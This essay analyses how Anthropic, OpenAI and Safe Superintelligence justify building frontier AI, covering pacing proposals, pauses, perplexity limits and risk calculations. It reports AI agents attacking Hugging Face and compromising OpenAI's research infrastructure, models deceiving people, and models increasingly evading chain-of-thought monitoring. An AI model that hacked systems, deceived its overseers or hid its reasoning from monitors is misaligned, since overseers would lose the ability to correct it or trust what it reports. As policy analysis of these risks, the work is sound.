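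In the discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a commenter recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to stay near the frontier to keep its research relevant, but not lead, to avoid accelerating the race. This account is second-hand, though it matches the reasons Anthropic gave for needing large models. The same commenter wondered whether Claude had been slightly ahead of every public model when Anthropic released it.

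Even Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back may not have slowed anyone down. Several people in the discussion credited Anthropic with passing up the investment and attention it could have won by launching before ChatGPT. But another participant guessed, with about 30% confidence, that OpenAI developed ChatGPT in substantial part because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude.

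This restraint did not last. Critics have accused Anthropic's leaders of giving early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. They say the company then launched models that advanced the frontier, beginning with Claude 3 Opus, without clearly acknowledging that its policy had changed. By September 2026, Anthropic was "currently winning" the race that Amodei wanted to slow, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

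When the policy changed, the justification had to change too. A company that stays slightly behind the frontier can say that it is studying what others would have built anyway. Once it leads, it decides how soon some capabilities first exist, so it has to argue that the influence it gains makes up for this.

### Why Amodei came to favour slowing down

In a long essay published in January 2026, Amodei did not ask for a slowdown. He urged democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read the essay as essentially affirming a commitment to racing, on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless. In June Amodei conceded that AI might soon look less like aeroplanes and more like nuclear material that could be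 made into a weapon, and that this might require harsher measures, but he did not want to "get ahead of ourselves".

Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. Two developments had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, and he feared that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worried that within 6–12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

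He still thinks he was right to reject a pause in 2023, when developers could have done little with the extra time. He says studying the alignment risks of that year's models was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models can act coherently in the world and deceive people, which makes them worth studying, so he believes "even an extra year or two" of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk.

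This is less of a break with the 2023 document than it may seem. Anthropic had always held that the important problems would show up only in capable systems. On that view, it makes sense to move quickly while models are too weak for anyone to learn much from them, then slowly once they are informative and dangerous. CA23 describes Anthropic less flatteringly, as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, with a plan to then pause and use its lead for alignment research before resuming development. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month.

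If that is right, Anthropic's lead cannot provide a year or two, and Amodei's plan does not assume that it will. His first step is embedded evaluators, which Anthropic adopted alone. He writes that they are needed because, in the company's own reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). The second step is for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. The third is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, which he does not want to build powerful AI first.

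The November essay turns this into an outline for legislation. According to the passages Lifland quotes, the government could block a developer from training a model or using it internally, whereas Amodei's June proposal covered only deployment. Developers would also have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The waiting period is meant to prevent what Amodei calls "full RSI", in which models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

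Lifland's group expects such a wait to delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. Most of the year or two would have to come from other measures, such as blocking more capable models until safety improves enough. Anthropic's own 14-day version and its delay to the next training run are smaller still. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 km/h while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. After reading the November essay, he changed the lower speed to 85 km/h.

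Anthropic's commercial plans push in the opposite direction. In October 2026 it filed an S-1, the document a company gives American regulators and investors before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, summarises the core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and says that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, so the company can pursue much of it and oppose the extreme without contradicting itself. But it will have to decide how much is too much while telling investors that its business depends on getting close to that limit.

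### What Anthropic claims about alignment

Anthropic does not claim that alignment is already solved. In 2023 it treated that as one possibility among several, and its alignment researchers now say that it is false. Amodei gives his belief that AI can be built safely as a reason not to stop. A method that nobody will find until 2060 would be no reason to continue in 2026, so he must mean that alignment is solvable in time, not only in principle.

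But Amodei attaches conditions. He says that people can make the risks very small "with the right choices", including choices by governments and other companies. The gain from an extra year or two also depends on getting that time and using it for alignment. In January, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described him as optimistic only if AI leaders and governments became more candid and took the threats more seriously. So the claim is roughly that alignment is solvable in time if the people in charge slow down and act well.

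The conditions help reconcile this with his estimate of a 25% chance that things go really badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 2% if people make the right choices and 50% if they don't. An overall risk of 25% then implies about a 52% chance that they make the right choices.

Some public statements are harder to reconcile with this account. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That is weak evidence of what anyone there expects, since companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves legally. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) describes a television interview that September in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans.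 According to Soares, the closest Amodei came to answering was to say that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Few people would describe a one-in-four chance of disaster that way. Amodei may have lowered his estimate, or he may have been assuming that the right choices would be made.

A conditional claim is also hard to refute, because even if governments and competitors never slow down, it can still be true that the risk would have been small if they had. But Anthropic is building under whatever conditions hold, so its decision should depend on how likely the right choices are as well as on what they would achieve. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

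Anthropic has also shifted the burden of proof. In 2023 it said it would act as though alignment might be unsolvable until it had sufficient evidence to the contrary. In 2026 Amodei said the company would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible. The two rules differ when the evidence is inconclusive, as Anthropic expected it to be until very powerful systems exist.

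## OpenAI's stated reasons for building frontier AI

OpenAI cites safety less than Anthropic does as a reason for building frontier AI. Its main reason has always been the good that AI could do, provided that many people share in it. But in 2023, it set a goal of solving alignment within four years.

### Benefits, access and influence

OpenAI (2015) announced its founding as a non-profit research company that aimed to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without having to make a profit. It thought human-level AI could do society enormous good, or enormous damage if people built or used it badly. Because nobody could predict when such AI would come within reach, OpenAI thought it important to have a leading institution that put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest".

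That is a kind of safety rationale, but the danger it addresses is mainly that the wrong people will lead. OpenAI did not discuss whether anyone could control the systems themselves. It did want wide access, and hoped AI would be spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the announcement with that wording on the day it was made, but the word "safely" is missing from the copy now on OpenAI's website.

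OpenAI still puts benefits and access first. *Our principles*, by its chief executive (Altman, 2026), listed democratisation, empowerment and universal prosperity before "resilience", which covers most of the risks. Six weeks later, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) gave the company three goals: an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth, and a personal AGI for everyone on Earth.

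This reduces OpenAI's dependence on solving alignment but doesn't remove it. If OpenAI announced that alignment was unsolvable, it could still defend selling today's models to people who want help with a medical bill, but it could hardly defend building superintelligence, because nobody would benefit from a system that had escaped human control. OpenAI accepted something close to this in November 2025, when it wrote that "obviously" no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them robustly.

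Altman and Pachocki also favor wide access partly for safety reasons. They believe that concentrated power makes societies fragile, so the future will be safer if many people hold the power that AI brings. Wide access addresses a danger that would remain even if alignment were solved, such as a dictator with a perfectly obedient AI, but it does little about an AI that obeys nobody.

OpenAI's reason for being at the frontier is closer to Anthropic's than its reason for selling AI is. Pachocki recalls that around 2017 the company became convinced that progress came from computing power. It sought far more computing power than it had planned because it believed this was the only way to stay at the frontier and "influence the impacts of AGI". He now gives the same reason for working towards recursive self-improvement, although he does not think the field as a whole should greatly accelerate AI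 research.

### Learning by releasing

OpenAI's best-known safety argument is for gradual deployment. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) argues that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so nobody could plan for AGI without experience of deployed systems. A developer should therefore release a series of increasingly powerful systems, see what goes wrong while the stakes are fairly low, and correct it before the next release. A developer that worked in secret and then released something enormously powerful might have only "one shot to get it right". Gradual release would also give governments and the public time to adapt.

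OpenAI later explained that this depends on how AI progresses. *How we think about safety and alignment* says OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, developers should practice by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI did this when it at first withheld its language model GPT-2, though Altman now calls the worry about that model misplaced. OpenAI now expects a continuous series of systems, in which people learn from each one how to make the next one safe, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

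The argument works only if errors show up in use while they are still small enough to survive, developers have time to fix them before a more capable model arrives, and the lessons from one model apply to the next. Bad medical advice from a chatbot fits these conditions well, since people notice it and the company can retrain the model. But releasing a model that behaves well only because it is too weak to get away with misbehaving would produce only reassuring evidence.

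Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, rejects the assumption that AI will develop continuously and expects sudden phase changes. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who used to lead OpenAI's policy research, objected to the burden of proof in the company's account, which he thought favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Scott Alexander had made a similar complaint about the 2023 plan in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He compared OpenAI to an oil company that regrets nothing, intends to keep drilling, and promises to behave very well at some unspecified later date. He wondered whether such a company's profits would bias it towards waiting for a final proof of crisis that never came.

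OpenAI has never said that errors will always be correctable. In 2023 it wrote that the balance of benefits and dangers could shift, and that it would then significantly change its deployment plans. It has since said that it might release some future systems only to trusted users, or release an AI's outputs but not the AI itself. It is hard to notice when errors have stopped being correctable, and gradual deployment offers no method for doing so.

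Cautious release also applies only after a model is finished. It would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because they attacked from a testing environment.

### Four years to align superintelligence

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike that would try to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", or by July 2027. OpenAI said it had no way to control a superintelligent system, since existing methods relied on human supervision. It called the goal incredibly ambitious and said success was not guaranteed, but it was optimistic because many ideas had shown promise in early experiments and researchers could study much of the problem in existing models.

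In a footnote, OpenAI said that success would require evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety communities that the problem was solved.

In the announcement, OpenAI gave a date for alignment methods (*M*) but not for catastrophic capability (*C*), saying only that superintelligence could arrive "this decade". The claim that alignment was solvable in time therefore also depended on the assumption that superintelligence would take at least four years or that OpenAI would wait.

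OpenAI planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it on vast amounts of computing power, and use it to align more capable systems step by step. To align that first system, OpenAI needed a training method that worked on tasks too hard for people to judge, probably with AI systems helping to evaluate other AI systems. It would then check the result by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the network. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether these checks detected them.

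OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over the four years. Because that amount was fixed, it would be only 2% of the company's computing power if the total later grew tenfold. Even so, half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the allocation.

The team lasted about ten months. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, and Leike and several colleagues resigned, according to The Blaze. Sutskever also left. This suggests that a promise with a deadline does not firmly bind the company that makes it, but it is weak evidence about whether alignment is solvable, because the programme ran for less than a quarter of its planned time and apparently without the promised resources.

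OpenAI continued to work on alignment in other groups, including the Alignment and Safety Systems teams named in *Hello World*, the first post on its alignment research blog. In October 2025, Altman named two dates that replaced the old one, September 2026 for an AI assistant with the research skills of an intern and March 2028 for a stronger AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. By its own measurements, OpenAI met the first goal. *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an automated research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

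The second date falls eight months after the Superalignment deadline. The original plan was to build an automated researcher and have it solve alignment by that deadline, so OpenAI now expects to have the researcher only after its work was due to be finished. The new target is also looser. A general AI researcher could work on alignment or on capability, and in June Altman and Pachocki said only that AI "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by then. OpenAI has not set a new date for solving alignment.

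OpenAI will very probably miss the deadline for its old target, which is seven months away. AI research is moving quickly enough that a breakthrough is possible, but Leike and Pachocki both say the problem is unsolved, and OpenAI would also have to convince many people who are less optimistic than they are.

### Using AI to align AI

OpenAI proposed the idea behind Superalignment before it formed the team. In *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), it wrote that a method for aligning systems of any capability was "likely very difficult" to find. It planned instead to build and align a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, then use that system to help align its successors. OpenAI expected this to be easier than aligning AGI because this system would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields. It also thought language models were suited to the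 work because they already contained a lot of information about human values, did not pursue goals of their own without further training, and could do research without unrestricted access to the internet.

Whether this can work depends on which abilities AI develops first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI capability rises by ten points a year, that an AI can do useful alignment research at 60 points, and that a misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe at 75. People then have 18 months to use AI for alignment research before it reaches the dangerous level. If that level is 55 instead, AI becomes dangerous six months before it can help, and developers must know how to align it before they can safely use it. Slowing progress to five points a year would stretch the 18 months to three years, but it would not change which ability comes first. To change that, developers would have to change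 what they train models to be good at.

OpenAI conceded in 2022 that the least capable models that could help with alignment research "might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned".

Some of the evidence since then is discouraging. By September 2026, OpenAI had a model with a "critical" cybersecurity rating, 18 months before it expected to have an automated researcher. People still had to steer its research agents a lot, intervening at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

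There is a plausible reason for this. Pachocki says that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others, and OpenAI has written that safety is harder to measure, and so harder to optimise, than something like solving maths problems. A trainer can tell whether an agent has broken into a computer much more easily than whether alignment research is good. However, a critical cybersecurity rating doesn't mean that a model could defeat humanity. AI also already helps with alignment experiments that produce a clear score, like the one in which Anthropic's agents far outperformed two human researchers.

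One objection to OpenAI's plan is that it concedes that people can't solve alignment by themselves. OpenAI more or less agrees, since Altman and Pachocki believe that sufficient progress will need AI systems working alongside researchers. Pachocki also doubts that anyone will soon have a satisfactory theory of how models generalise, "at least without the help of more powerful AI".

OpenAI argues that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it. People would write less of the research and spend more time reviewing what AI systems wrote, with help from other AI systems. In one early experiment, a model wrote critical comments on summaries of texts, and people who read the comments found 50% more flaws in the summaries on average. The comments helped even when people had written the summaries to make false claims look plausible.

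The answer is partly right. People can sometimes check and use solutions they could not have produced. For example, they can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors by hand, even if no one could have found the factors that way. Alignment research has no equivalent check. People in the 2022 experiment could at least read the original text, but reviewers checking that a training method will make a superintelligent system safe need to know how the system would act in situations that nobody has tried.

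Checking may also be getting harder. OpenAI has relied mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning that modern models write out before they answer. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this reasoning, so that training doesn't directly encourage models to hide bad intentions. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. Pachocki is hopeful that researchers can find remedies, but expects AI progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring.

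OpenAI says it is pursuing automated research partly because it could help solve alignment. If people need more capable AI to solve alignment, slow progress on the problem becomes an argument for building that AI. A developer with this plan can admit that alignment is too hard for humans and still have a reason to continue, as long as it claims that AI can become useful for alignment research before it becomes dangerous.

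### Pausing and pacing in 2026

In April, Altman wrote that there would probably be periods when OpenAI had to work with governments and other developers to solve serious alignment problems "before proceeding further". In June, he and Pachocki called for an international body that could slow frontier development when necessary. (OpenAI's Charter already included a promise to assist other organisations instead of racing them in the last stages before AGI.)

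On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, while it strengthened security and monitoring. Some research continued during the pause, and some work resumed early under tighter controls.

On 7 August, OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra to more secure environments after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, but use for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the combined total fell by only about 2%. Restricting the riskiest model was still worthwhile, but it barely reduced the amount of research. OpenAI likewise wrote that discussions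 about the pace of AI should cover where the freed computing power goes.

Altman told reporters that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI while in Washington, and that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that he had talked to the White House about building tools for pacing that the government could use later if needed. He has since taken OpenAI's staff through three proposals that the industry has discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*.

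*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) made the most specific public proposal. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. If it gives probability *p* to the token that comes next, its *loss* on that token is −ln *p*. Pretraining loss is the average of this loss over many tokens, and *perplexity* is *e*^(pretraining loss), so both fall as predictions improve. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

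Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from improvements in this kind of prediction. He expects further transformative abilities when log perplexity reaches about 0.68–0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal for "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

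A rule that limited capability until safety research succeeded would weaken OpenAI's dependence on the claim that alignment is solvable in time, because developers would stay below the limit if the research never succeeded. But a better monitor would only show people what a model was doing, and they would still need a way to make it behave as intended. As of early December 2026, the limits are a proposal and not a commitment.

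Loss is also an imperfect measure. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token and makes them look closer to any fixed limit. Developers could largely correct for this by measuring loss per character. A harder problem is that pretraining loss does not reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), notes this problem in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but he welcomed Pachocki's article and published Anthropic's own loss curve in response.

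Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much the omission matters, using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier of downloadable models (95% confidence interval 35–75%). If this carries over to the leading companies' models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that a cap would be good but weaker than other proposals, partly because developers could game it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly.

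### Safe Superintelligence

After leaving OpenAI, Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company's only announced product is a safe superintelligent system. He is now its chief executive, according to SmarterX.

Few companies could depend more heavily on alignment being solvable than Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI can point to the people its current models help, and Anthropic can point to its influence on competitors, but Safe Superintelligence has announced nothing it could sell if alignment turned out to be unsolvable. It also can't learn from gradual deployment, so it has to find its mistakes in the laboratory. Having no customers waiting for a release should make it easier to delay, but this is an advantage only if its investors are patient and competitors do not build superintelligence first.

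In his comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Sutskever wrote that dealing with the power of future AI will require "unprecedented measures", such as the pacing tools the statement requests, and that these will work only if countries act together. So he does not assume his company can deliver a solution regardless of what others do.

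## Justifications that do not rest on solving alignment

In one sentence of his November essay, Amodei gives four reasons against stopping AI development: stopping is infeasible, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and people can build it safely. Only the last is plainly about alignment. If any of the others were enough on its own, a developer could admit that alignment might not be solvable in time and still have grounds to build.

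### Someone else will build it

Amodei argues that when many companies can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously. People are less likely to lose control of a model if its developer trains it carefully, can see what is happening inside it and will hold it back when something looks wrong. He also expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse.

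In the simple model, this is the case where *q* is close to 1, and it supports building only if a developer's care lowers the risk. If others are certain to build dangerous AI and nobody can align it, a careful developer doesn't make the world safer by joining in. It also does no harm unless it brings the catastrophe forward, in which case everyone alive loses a year of life for each year of acceleration. The certainty that others will build therefore removes an objection to building but doesn't provide a reason to build. Defence doesn't provide one either, because a defensive system that its owner can't control is another danger.

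The claim that others will build superintelligence whatever anyone does is also uncertain. The forum post *Plan 1 and Plan 2* quotes the physicist Max Tegmark's summary of the usual view, which is that superintelligence is inevitable because of some mixture of capitalism, competitive pressure, weak regulation and China, so it is better if one's own company or country builds it first. Governments could change at least some of those things. According to Weinberg (2026), in *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?*, a working group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday recently concluded that a pause of at least a decade would be feasible if world leaders wanted one and could either trust each other to pause or detect cheating reasonably quickly. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models, and over time would replace most or all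 of the existing ones with chips that are only practical for running approved models.

The group assumes that leaders are willing, so it doesn't show that a pause is likely. But it suggests that the obstacle is more political than technical, and developers have some influence on politics and on each other. One commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* calls Amodei one of the people most responsible for the race that Anthropic cites to justify itself. Whether or not that is fair, Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field, so a leading company can't treat its competitors' speed as fixed.

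### Authoritarian states must not get there first

A dictator with obedient AI would no longer need soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, so the regime could be very hard to remove. Better alignment would increase this danger, because the AI would obey more reliably. Democracies therefore have a reason to lead in AI that does not depend on making it safer.

But a country gains from winning only if it can control what it has built. As an example with invented numbers, suppose racing gives democracies a 90% chance of being first but leaves only a 30% chance that the winner, whoever it is, controls its system. Slowing down cuts the chance of being first to 60% and raises the chance of control to 50%. If AI under democratic control is worth 100 points, AI under a dictator's control 20, and loss of control 0, racing is worth 27.6 points on average and slowing down is worth 34.

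The result depends heavily on how bad the dictatorship would be. If it scores −100, much worse than losing control, racing is worth 24 points and slowing down only 10. So someone who thinks an AI-backed dictatorship would be bad enough can reasonably favour racing even at a high risk of losing control. If nobody can control the winning system, though, both strategies score zero however bad the dictatorship would have been, so the argument for racing requires some chance, even a low one, that alignment succeeds.

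It also treats the other side's behaviour as fixed. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Amodei partly agrees. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips. He also welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other.

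### Influence and early warning

A company at the frontier can influence laws and rivals, as Anthropic hopes to do through the race to the top. It may also learn of dangers before anyone else. One commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes the view that governments won't seriously consider a pause until they have seen frightening demonstrations. On this view, a careful company might do best to race to build systems capable of such demonstrations, rally world leaders with them, and use its remaining lead to work on safety.

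Influence on rivals' safety methods helps only if the methods work. Anthropic planned in 2023 to sound an alarm if alignment looked hopeless. The case for such a warning doesn't depend on the uncertain claim that alignment is solvable, but it does depend on governments believing the warning and acting in time, which is also uncertain.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes several ways that warnings can misfire. If a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. If they ignore a call to pause and no catastrophe follows, they may distrust the next call. A warning that comes late enough to be convincing may itself be an accident, as when OpenAI's agents attacked another company last summer.

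Even successful influence on rivals can backfire. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that selfish actors should accept larger gambles with AI than would be rational for humanity as a whole, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. Suppose a company would launch a system at any risk of catastrophe below 50%. A technique that cuts the risk from 60% to 45% would then lead the company to launch a system it would otherwise have held back.

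### Spending a lead on alignment

The blogger Scott Alexander has turned these arguments about rivals and leads into a plan. His essay *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) criticises a position he calls "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". He describes it as the view that companies that take alignment seriously should stop building AI, their employees should quit, and countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whether or not anyone else does. He objects that its supporters have no plan for what happens if the race continues.

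Alexander sorts the alternatives into two plans. Plan A is a global pause, ideally for decades. Plan C applies if there is no global pause. Under Plan C, the companies that take alignment seriously would agree to pause among themselves for as long as their joint lead over the rest lasts, which might be two months or six. They would "burn the lead" on alignment research, then release a superintelligence they hope is aligned just before a less careful company could overtake them. They would leave the pause until the end so that they could use AI on the brink of superintelligence to do the research.

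He calls Plan C dangerous and would much prefer Plan A, but he complains that people are throwing away the chance to carry out Plan C well for a tiny improvement, or none, in the odds of Plan A. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, agrees. Precautions such as extra monitoring or delay cost money, so a company needs a lead to afford them. Decker argues that if the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

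Several people who favour stopping replied within days. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller capability experiments. It moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if others don't follow. Because the company acts alone, it can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors.

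A failed pause of this kind would use up part of the lead and leave the rest for Plan C. But the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and Irving himself says companies tend not to act on such evidence.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, grants what he considers Alexander's best point, that a global pause probably won't happen and many of the good outcomes therefore depend on Plan C. But he expects, though he isn't sure, that reasonable calls to stop also help Plan C on balance. He also considers it obvious that people who quit the major companies while raising the alarm have an effect. If so, a developer's employees can gain, by quitting, some of the influence that supposedly requires being at the frontier.

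In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He finds it much more thoughtful in tone than open calls for American dominance, but "functionally" the same. He sees the same argument in both, that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should accelerate to get there before the bad guys. He appeals to a principle he learned from Alexander's older essays, that we should treat people in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Every competitor can tell itself that it is the good one, and they would all race if they all followed Plan C.

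Alexander replied that he had always put a mutual pause first, and that failing to get one doesn't oblige the better side to surrender. In a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says he would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil, or ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. In one of the comparisons Pace offers instead, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would cause human extinction, whoever fired them. One country is secretly building an arsenal to threaten everyone with extinction and seize power, and a second country, with better intentions, races to do the same first. Pace asks whether the government that uncovers the first plot should reward the second country or punish it.

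These analogies differ on whether it matters who wins. A Ukrainian victory would not destroy Ukraine, so in Alexander's example it is clearly better if the better side wins. In Pace's example, the weapons are equally deadly whoever holds them. Which analogy fits AI depends largely on whether a careful company could align a superintelligence that a careless one could not, so people who disagree about alignment are unlikely to settle the matter with analogies.

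Plan C relies on the claim that alignment can be solved in a few months. If the remaining research would take today's researchers ten years, AI would have to speed it up 20-fold to finish within a six-month lead, or 60-fold within a two-month lead. In an earlier forum comment, Alexander was less interested in whether alignment is easy or hard than in how hard it would be for 10,000 copies of an advanced AI working for a subjective century. To fit a century into six months, each copy would have to work about 200 times as fast as a person. That may be possible for reading and reasoning, but an experiment that involves training a large model can't finish before the training does.

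The companies would also have to trust the AI that does the work. In *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, people eventually hand over much of this research to AI systems. One of its writers agreed in a discussion of the scenario that making the systems philosophically competent enough may be very difficult and "not happen by default". Plan A allows far more time than Plan C. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) on the 80,000 Hours Podcast that it would replace the race with roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development.

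Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long been pessimistic about alignment, think solving it would take much more than a few extra months. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect superintelligence to wipe out humanity if people build it with knowledge and techniques close to today's. If they are right, Plan C would only delay that disaster by a few months. Mowshowitz respects this view but is not fully convinced, and adds that superintelligence might end in disaster even if alignment is solved.

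Plan C requires a weaker claim than the usual one that alignment is solvable in time. A developer can admit that nobody will solve the problem before the dangerous stage, and that a solution at the last moment is quite unlikely. But if the months provided by the company's lead make no difference, the lead is useless for alignment and racing for it has only brought the danger closer.

### Benefits large enough to outweigh the risk

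Bostrom's argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* avoids most of these problems because it doesn't require anyone to make AI safer. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may reasonably accept a high risk of dying in surgery if the alternative is a slower but certain death. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically. Superintelligence might cure all diseases and reverse ageing.

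His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have on average 40 years left to live. With it, he assumes that they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends a good deal on the assumed cure. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the acceptable risk would fall to one in three. If it also made those years twice as good, the limit would rise to two in three.

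Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. If people have 40 years left on average, roughly 2.5% of the population dies during each year of waiting. Suppose the risk is 50% and a year of research cuts it by a tenth, to 45%. The typical person's chance of living to see a successful launch rises from 50% to about 54%, so waiting is worthwhile. If the risk is only 10%, a year's wait lowers that chance from 90% to about 89%. In most of Bostrom's cases the best delay is a few years at most. Very slow safety progress also favours an early launch, because waiting reduces the risk so little. The exception is when the risk is extreme and research hardly reduces it, in which case the best choice in the model is never to launch.

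This justification requires some chance of alignment, but about 3% is enough in the simplest case. A developer could think failure is very likely, be no safer than its rivals, and still believe that building is better for people now alive.

Bostrom's more detailed advice relies more on alignment research. He suggests moving quickly to AI that is capable enough to deploy, then pausing for months or a few years. He expects a "safety windfall" at that point, a burst of rapid progress once researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. Plan C rests on much the same hope, and without the windfall a short pause would achieve little.

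Bostrom also models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a one-in-five chance of killing everyone would pass such a test four times out of five. The tests still help because they tend to catch the most dangerous systems, but Bostrom notes that their value depends on whether the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results.

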